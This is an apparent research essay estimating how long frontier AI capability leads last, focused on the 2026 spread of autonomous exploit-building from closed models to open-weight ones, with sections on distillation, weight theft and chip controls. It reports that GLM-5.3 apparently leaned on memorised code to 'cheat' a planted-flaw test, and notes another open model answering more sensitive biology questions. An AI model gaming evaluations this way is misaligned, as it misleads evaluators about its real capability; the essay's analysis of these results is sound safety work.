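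By contrast, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, February 2026) argues that open models were holding at around six months behind the best closed models and would most likely stay six to nine months behind. Lambert says open models do catch up with any given closed model, but by then the best closed models can do something new and valuable. He expects open models to stay close in coding, where public code and automatic checking make training easier, and to struggle as closed developers move into law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is private. He also says open models have stayed much closer than he expected, given how much more money and computing power the American companies have.

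Tests by Artificial Analysis can support either the view that the lag is shrinking or the view that it is steady. On the company's Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the lag of record-setting open models peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on that index, which reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin meant this as a cautionary example. Across 18 separate benchmarks from the same company, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown slightly.

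When Raschka took his measurements on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on the Progress Index. Dborin had extrapolated a different index.

An older check also found no narrowing on *WeirdML*, a private benchmark of unfamiliar machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported in 2025 that open models still hadn't matched the advance OpenAI made with its first reasoning models eleven months earlier.

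Epoch's scores fit Lambert's view better, at least up to 2025. Open-weight models took an average of 141 days to match the records that closed models set in 2024, and 216 days to match those set in 2025. The lag in coding, and perhaps in cyber, has probably shrunk since 2024, but there is no good evidence that the lag in general capability has steadily shrunk.

Moonshot's latest models may be changing that. In July 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models on Epoch's index and estimated that they would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model. The estimate for Moonshot alone was late December 2026. scaling01 also estimated that Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly as capable as Mythos Preview. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on 4 November, seven months after the Mythos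 announcement. The forecast hasn't strictly failed, because it used Epoch's index rather than the Progress Index, but the lead over open weights seems to have ended sooner than the trend suggested.

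## The spread of autonomous exploit-building in 2026

Average lags are a poor guide to how long any one dangerous capability stays exclusive. In 2026, the ability to build exploits without human help spread from one company's internal model to a model that could be downloaded for free, and outsiders tested enough models along the way to date most of the steps.

Epoch AI points out that an attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit that uses it. A model can be good at one of these steps and poor at the other, which explains much of the disagreement about how long the lead lasted.

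### From Anthropic to OpenAI

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted it to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws. Anthropic has since reorganised the programme into three access tiers, which security teams can apply for.

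Mythos Preview was a big step up from earlier models. According to DataNorth AI's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, it scored 83.1% on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also turned 72.4% of the flaws it had identified into working exploits, which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

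Anthropic's lead over other companies lasted two or three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI found that it was about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two slightly older models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 50% of the time. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, and GPT-5.5 was the second. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that Mythos Preview finished it in three in ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two in ten.

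The lead lasted 16 days if we count to 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and at most 23 if we count to the end of the month. That is far too short for OpenAI to have studied Mythos Preview and trained a model to match it, so OpenAI must already have been close to that level. The Decoder also reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any company whose models were among the best at programming would soon have reached this level without copying anyone.

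These dates are for announced models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, but we don't have the equivalent date for GPT-5.5, so we can't tell how long only one company had the capability internally.

It is also debatable how exclusive the capability was in April. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that security researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and the security company Aisle claimed in June that its own AI agents were beating Mythos in several tests. Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) links to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more help from its user. Anthropic's unique advantage in early April was probably a model that needed little help, more than an ability to find bugs that nobody else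 could.

GPT-5.5 also made the capability much more widely available. Schneier notes that OpenAI released the model to the general public, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to its partners. Anthropic could no longer decide who got access to the capability, though OpenAI could still monitor and ban its own users.

### From closed models to open weights

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June, performed about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as closed models from February. However, it stalled partway through a longer test, "The Last Ones", and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. A long run cost about $46, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker on a fixed budget could afford nearly twice as many tries.

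A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. By the standard of finishing the attack at least once in ten attempts, open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview in a little under four months, counting to the release of Kimi K3's weights in late July. Mythos Preview succeeded three times, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found the model particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Despite its success on the simulated network, however, it didn't fully exploit any of the browser flaws in ExploitBench.

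Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, after extra safety checks. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

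GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench it scored only 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, as the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen report. In two timed exploit-building tests they also cite, GLM-5.3 completed 105 and 130 tasks, while Mythos 5, a closed model, completed 181 and 247.

The difference comes mostly from what each benchmark measures. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a known flaw in a real program and has to write an input that triggers it. This is a narrower skill than finding a new flaw, and well short of building an exploit. A model can also cause many crashes but find few new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, cites a figure from CyberGym's creators that 759 crashes yielded only nine new flaws confirmed by hand.

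CyberGym may also have become too easy to separate the best models. Mythos 5 scored less than a point higher than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3's result is weak evidence of which of the two it matches.

Memorized code is another problem for tests of flaw-finding. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it is unclear whether open or closed models gain more from it.

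ExploitBench is the better guide to exploit-building, and the best open-weight score on it rose quickly. CAISI measured 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3, and Z.ai later reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, though Z.ai ran its own test and its settings may have differed from CAISI's. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

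### Why the estimates for GLM-5.3 differ

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues went further, writing that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

Their own test supports their claim well. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 can also turn published Firefox security fixes into exploits before users receive the update.

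But Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which was almost five months old when GLM-5.3's weights came out. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5, which the US government had already restricted in June, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. So GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview and still be well behind the frontier, as its ExploitBench score suggests it was. Mythos 5 may itself have been behind the frontier, since OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was already beating it on key benchmarks in June, according to Axios.

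Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks that required the model to choose a route, coordinate several dependent steps and recover from mistakes. The model completed three of them at least once each. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

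Pogorelec adds that closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.3's weights came out eight or nine months later. That gap is only a rough measure, because GPT-5.2 began the progression and may not have completed the same three attacks.

The most confusing estimate is Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry writes that GLM-5.3 scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months "earlier", and the meaning of the estimate depends heavily on which date "earlier" is measured from.

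On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the same result matched the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from that date gives late March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Counting back from the release of the weights in late August would instead give late January or February, the time of Claude Opus 4.6. That would put GLM-5.3 far behind Mythos Preview and make Anthropic's claim look badly exaggerated.

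The October reading is probably right. CAISI had already put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, so the August reading would mean that GLM-5.3 had made almost no progress, even though its exploit-building scores had more than doubled. If Epoch counted back from October, GLM-5.3's lag when its weights came out was only four to five months, in line with Anthropic's result. The other two months or so passed between the release of the weights and Epoch's publication.

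The table puts all the comparisons on the same clock, ending with the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

| Who compared | What the model had to do | Closed yardstick | GLM-5.3's result | Time from yardstick to open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, on CyberGym | Trigger known flaws | Mythos 5 (out by mid-June) | Slightly ahead | At least 2.5 months |
| Z.ai, on ExploitBench | Build browser exploits | Mythos 5 | Well behind | Not matched |
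| Fasano and colleagues | Build complete exploits | Mythos Preview (7 April) | About level | Under 5 months |
| Barry | About fifteen benchmarks, mostly exploit-building | Frontier of late March to late April, if counted from October | About level | 4 to 5 months |
| Irregular | Carry out multi-stage attacks | Start of a similar progression with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 3 of 13 completed | 8 to 9 months |

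Both Anthropic and Z.ai have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and evidence that a free rival is dangerous helps its case for caution about open releases. Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and KrASIA reports that its shares rose more than 2,000% between January and late June. The company promoted GLM-5.3 as an alternative to restricted models like Mythos, for open-source developers and smaller security teams. Newsroom America (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is campaigning for more open American models.

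Anthropic and Z.ai disagree about whether Z.ai's model should be public, but both benefit if people think it is close to Mythos, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it looks. Z.ai deserves some credit for publishing an ExploitBench score that made its model look much worse than Mythos 5, and Anthropic for conceding that a free model had caught up with one of its own. Still, I put more weight on Epoch, CAISI and Japan's institute because they don't sell competing models.

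### How the leads compare with the ladder model

The same capability gives very different lead durations depending on who has to reproduce it and how well.

The lead over the first rival lasted 16 to 23 days. In the ladder model, the average wait for the first copy is 1.7 months with three followers who each take five months on average to copy, and half a month with ten. The real wait falls between the two, but this is only weak support for a model of copying, since OpenAI almost certainly didn't copy Mythos Preview. The lead was also short by the standards of closed developers. If their leads last 104 days on average and end at a constant rate, only about one in five would end within 23 days.

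On Anthropic's exploit-building test, the lead over open-weight models lasted about 143 days, from 7 April to roughly 28 August. A model with a single follower and an average wait of five months fits this closely. So does the corrected model, which adds a random wait averaging 100 days to a fixed delay of 100 days. In the corrected model, about 35% of leads end within 143 days.

A single lead is only weak evidence for choosing between these models. If we start with even odds between the corrected model and a purely random wait with the same 200-day average, a lead of 143 days moves the odds to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the corrected model. The odds are about 2.2 to 1 if we count from February, when Anthropic's staff got access, and about 3 to 1 if we use Kimi K3's success on the simulated network.

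The lead in the hardest kind of exploit-building had not ended when GLM-5.3 came out. Mythos 5 was at least two and a half months old by then and still far ahead on ExploitBench. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, may have ended that lead since, but none of these tests included that model.

Open developers matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test in less than five months, faster than their earlier lag would have predicted. AISI had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models released before April, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open developers had stayed the same distance behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview.

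This counts against the idea that a follower climbs one rung at a time at a steady speed. It doesn't establish full copying, because GLM-5.3 still finished well short of Mythos 5, and Z.ai may have climbed faster once it started training for cyber tasks. The estimates of the old lag and the jump also come from different sets of tests.

Relying on dramatic cases like this one may also make leads look shorter than they usually are. People tested this capability repeatedly because it was frightening and seemed to be spreading. A capability that stayed inside one company for two years would have left far fewer public scores.

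The end of a lead doesn't cause harm immediately, either. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, as Blanco reports. By the end of the month he was less comfortable. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had started calling "Black October". Lambert doesn't trace the wave to any one model, and his best guess is that defenders have been bringing in more people to patch the internet. But patching was still unfinished two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the preparation time that began with Project Glasswing was too short to fix everything.

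### Biological capabilities

These lags should not be applied to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions beyond cyber from its results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the comparisons of GLM-5.3 with closed models in the table above also use only cyber tests.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 about biology to test its safeguards. The model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI used for comparison. This shows that it was more willing to answer, but not whether it could give a novice real help. A weak model would also do badly on this test if it answered everything.

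To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, evaluators would have to run the same test on both, using models with known release dates. This is harder than in cyber, where a computer can check whether an exploit works, because finding out whether a model helps a novice do laboratory work takes people, equipment and time. By the time such a study ended, the open model it tested might have successors, so a lead in biology could end well before anyone had measured it.

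## How followers copy: methods, outputs and computing power

The ladder model describes copying with a single number, the rate μ. Each follower has the same chance of success every month, whatever the others do. Real followers can copy by reading about the leader's methods, hiring its staff, training on its model's answers or stealing the model itself. These routes work at different speeds, and most of them need computing power, which followers have much less of than the leader.

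### Published methods and the four-minute mile

Sometimes the most useful thing a follower can learn is that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which a second runner managed within weeks of the first. After one company makes a breakthrough, others work hard to repeat it because they know it can be done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months, and some used several times less computing power to train theirs.

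The copying rate therefore jumps when the leader reveals a capability. But even a company that understood every new trick on release day would need to train a new model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. That is close to the fixed delay of about 100 days that fits the measured leads of closed models over open-weight ones. Followers also have to learn which tricks work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so other people's discoveries don't save them most of the research.

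Followers also learn from one another. Lambert writes that many Chinese developers build on their peers' published innovations, while people in Silicon Valley share the latest technical secrets with friends after work. One explanation in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* is that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the remaining distance through post-training. If so, a single DeepSeek release helps several followers. American companies use Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

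Information leaked quickly in older industries as well. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals typically knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and it took them about a year or less to learn in detail how the resulting product or process worked. They learned from suppliers, customers, patents, staff who changed jobs and conversations between engineers, and by taking products apart. AI developers have often reproduced a whole capability in less time than Mansfield's firms took to learn how a rival's product worked.

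Copying a product was expensive even when the imitator knew how it worked. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). On average, imitation took about 70% as long as the original development and cost about 65% as much. In roughly one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. This is some evidence against models in which a follower can jump straight to the frontier for a modest price.

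Mansfield's earlier study, *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), followed twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. Firms became more likely to adopt an innovation as more of their rivals did. Adoption is easier than reproduction, because a brewery can buy a new bottling machine without knowing how to build one. But if AI developers behave similarly, each copy makes the remaining developers more likely to copy too.

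### Staff who change employer

Job moves are probably the channel that depends most on chance. A researcher may resign for personal reasons, join one rival, and bring knowledge of which experiments failed, which companies seldom publish. That rival then has a better chance of copying, while other followers gain little at first.

Staff also move towards the leader. Epoch AI cites people who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, but notes that researchers move the other way too, especially from universities to companies with more computing power. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These moves can raise λ, the leader's rate of climbing, as well as μ, so they may lengthen leads over Chinese developers even if they shorten leads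 among companies in San Francisco.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes an example from a 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and produced 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

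On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale, against the American companies' terms of use. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the "core" of their strategy and says that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

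The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Even so, we can't tell from their list how DeepSeek caught up with o1 in January 2025.

There is a similar dispute about Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert replies that Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected Kimi K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but had little time to use it.

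In February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

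Most public replies have come from the Chinese government. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the US not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

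Sources in the Reuters investigation disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### How much distillation helps

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gains. Lambert's earlier Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, examines Anthropic's February figures. He thinks DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax together may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used 20 billion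 tokens at a similar stage of training. But training on answers from the wrong model can make a model worse, so using them well is itself a research problem.

The measured benefit of training on another model's reasoning depends heavily on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the written-out reasoning of three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3%. The reasoning helped much less on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the model scored 12% to 16% with it and 11% with questions and answers alone.

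When a smaller "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher", larger students keep more of the teacher's ability. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with students trained on its outputs. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA.

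Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation could let a follower match a broad set of capabilities with several times less computing power. The reduction could be much larger for a single narrow skill, and some dangerous capabilities may be fairly narrow.

Others think these estimates make distillation look more important than it is. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that the big gains now come from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from its successes. A teacher's answers can give the student a quick start, but DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model could learn to reason without them. Lambert agrees that distillation is becoming less important. He thinks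 it helps most when a company enters a new field, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model rather than the strongest one.

The reinforcement learning that follows also helps explain how a student can beat its teacher. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to find and exploit ten non-public security flaws that Lebovic's team had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both alleged to be distilled copies of Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. A private test is hard to train for, so the result is good evidence against the White House's view that unauthorised copies only look comparable on selected benchmarks.

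This result is weaker evidence about distillation itself, because nobody has established how much of GLM-5.1's skill came from Claude. Ten flaws are also a small sample. When AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.1's successor two months later, they found it only about level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. By the time Lebovic wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI had newer models that beat GLM-5.1. A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from and still be behind the frontier, because the original is already a few months old when the distilled model is ready.

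Followers can't distill a model until they can query it, so how fast they copy by distillation depends on the leader's decisions about access. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

A wide gap between teacher and student can make distillation less effective, which would lower the copying rate for followers who are far behind. However, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found this effect only in some cases, and its size varied by task.

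### Theft of weights

Stealing a model's weights is the only channel that exactly matches full copying, and the thief needs no training run. Theft can end a lead before the public knows the model exists.

Stolen weights don't include the leader's training data, its methods or its next model, so the thief falls behind again as soon as the leader improves.

The rate of theft is very hard to estimate because successful thieves have good reasons to keep quiet and victims may not notice. In *Written Testimony* to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Mahmood discusses espionage alongside distillation and warns that the most serious methods would involve substantial support from the Chinese state. If so, the rate could rise suddenly when a government decides that a capability is worth the effort of stealing it, and it would differ greatly between government-backed developers and start-ups.

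Theft matters most for the longest leads. Suppose every other way of copying some capability failed and the rate of theft was 0.2 per year. The average lead would be five years, and 55% of leads would last more than three. This theft rate would barely shorten a lead that rivals were likely to end within six months anyway, but it would set a lower limit on the copying rate and so prevent a fat tail in lead durations.

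### The falling cost of old capabilities

A follower needs less computing power over time to reach any fixed level of capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the amount needed had halved about every eight months since 2012, so it falls by roughly two-thirds each year. Ho and colleagues found somewhat faster but broadly consistent rates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

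The price of using a model of a given standard has fallen faster still. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that it was dropping by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Training costs affect when a follower gets a capability, and these prices affect how many people can then afford to use it.

DeepSeek-R1 suggests that a follower can sometimes do much better than the average trend. R1 came out only a few weeks after the full version of o1, yet Epoch AI estimates that it took about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch guesses o1 took. The saving probably had several sources, since DeepSeek had good ideas of its own and OpenAI accused it of extracting o1's hidden reasoning.

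### Chips and the rising cost of the frontier

The newest capabilities are getting more expensive. Leading companies will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and most of their rivals can't match this. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China.

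Those shares show where the chips are, but their users may be elsewhere. Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (Park, 2026) reports an allegation that Moonshot got round US export controls by using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. On 16 November 2026, Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

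A simple calculation shows how the falling cost of a capability and the shortage of chips combine. Suppose a leader reaches a capability using all its computing power, and a follower has a tenth as much. The amount needed falls to a third each year. The follower's own supply grows 2.5 times a year, which is how fast Epoch AI finds that additions to the world's capacity are growing. The follower's position then improves by a factor of 3 × 2.5, or 7.5, each year, and it makes up a shortfall of *R* times in

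ln *R* / ln 7.5 years.

A follower with a tenfold shortfall in computing power takes about 14 months to close it. If distillation cuts the computing power needed by a factor of four (one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold"), the shortfall is 2.5 times and the follower takes about five and a half months.

| Follower's computing power | With distillation | Without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's, growing 2.5 times a year | 5.5 months | 14 months |
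| A twentieth of the leader's, growing 2.5 times a year | 10 months | 18 months |
| A tenth of the leader's, not growing | 10 months | 25 months |

The first figure is close to the 201-day average lead of closed models over open-weight ones. The agreement may be partly luck, because the fourfold saving is a guess and the calculation leaves out the time a training run takes. But the calculation suggests why companies with a tenth of the computing power are months behind instead of many years. The delay grows with the logarithm of the shortfall in computing power, so halving the follower's computing power adds only about four months.

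The table also shows why export controls could matter more if they slow the growth of a follower's supply than if they only reduce it once. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said the gap may already be widening.

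Controls also give followers more reason to distil. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that one expensive query to an American model can produce an example that a Chinese team uses many times. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, and thinks it is far easier to get access to a banned model than to get tens of thousands of smuggled chips. He still expects restrictions on chip sales to have much more effect than restrictions on distillation, which he thinks would be almost impossible to enforce fully.

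### Which assumptions fail

None of the simple model's assumptions about copying survives intact, but the errors don't all point the same way.

| Assumption | What happens instead | Effect on leads |
|---|---|---|
| A follower can copy from the first day | It usually has to learn of the capability, get access and train a model | Makes very short leads rarer |
| The copying rate stays constant as a capability ages | It rises as costs fall and knowledge spreads | Makes very long leads rarer |
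| The copying rate doesn't depend on the leader's resources | It falls if the leader's advantage in chips grows | Lengthens leads |
| A copy reaches the frontier | Only theft reliably does this | Lengthens leads in the newest capabilities |
| Followers succeed independently | They share methods, base models and teachers | Delays the first copy but brings the last one forward |
| All followers have the same rate | Money, chips, data and state support differ | Delays the last copy |

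Unequal copying rates can delay the second copy without changing the average time to the first. Two followers who each copy at a rate of 0.2 per month produce the first copy after 2.5 months on average and the second after 7.5. If their rates are 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the first copy still takes 2.5 months, because the combined rate is the same, but the second arrives after almost 11.

Companies already near the frontier, like OpenAI when it matched Claude Mythos Preview, are the main exception to the first row. A constant copying rate is still a fair approximation for them, though it reflects how often rivals finish similar work more than how often they copy.

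For open-weight followers, the delay at the start and the rising rate afterwards both make the length of leads vary less than it would if followers had a constant chance of catching up. This fits the measured leads, whose standard deviation was only half their average. A very long lead would probably need an unusual combination of a capability that stays expensive, a leader that reveals little about it, and followers who can't get enough chips.

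## Decisions to withhold, filter or delay a release

A follower that has reproduced a dangerous capability still has to decide whether to let others use it. The ladder model omits this decision and treats the lead as over once the capability is copied. In 2026, both leaders and followers made such decisions, and the US government made one for Anthropic that was in effect for 19 days. The delays announced by open-weight developers have added only about two weeks to leads of several months. Refusing to release at all could extend leads far more, but only if nearly every capable developer refuses.

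### Two waits instead of one

The model needs one rate for reproduction and another for release. The follower reproduces the capability at rate μ, as before, and then releases its model at rate ρ (rho). On average, outsiders can use the follower's model after

1/μ + 1/ρ.

If the two rates differ, the chance that this takes longer than *T* is

(ρe^(−μ*T*) − μe^(−ρ*T*)) / (ρ − μ).

The table uses the follower who takes five months on average to copy.

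| Average wait for release | Average time until outsiders have access | Longer than a year | Longer than three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 9% | 0.07% |
| Half a month | 5.5 months | 10% | 0.08% |
| 5 months | 10 months | 31% | 0.6% |
| 20 months | 25 months | 70% | 22% |

The slower of the two stages, copying or release, determines how common very long waits are. The public waits about as long for a follower who copies quickly but hesitates for 20 months before release as for one who copies slowly and releases at once.

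Developers usually schedule a release, so a fixed wait describes this stage better than a random one. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. It had planned a similar wait of about ten days for Kimi K3 in July. These waits start at the announcement, and the developer may have held the finished model for weeks before that.

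Measured leads already include most of this second wait, because they end when an open model comes out. Adding the full wait to the corrected model, which has a delay of 100 days and a random wait of 100 more, would therefore count most of it twice.

### What public dates leave out

Leaders also wait before they release. The lead that the public can measure is therefore

time to reproduce + follower's wait − leader's wait.

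Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 at most 171 days after Anthropic's staff got access, and published the weights about 14 days later. That puts the open weights 185 days after Anthropic's staff got access and 143 days after Anthropic's announcement, and the 143 days are the public lead.

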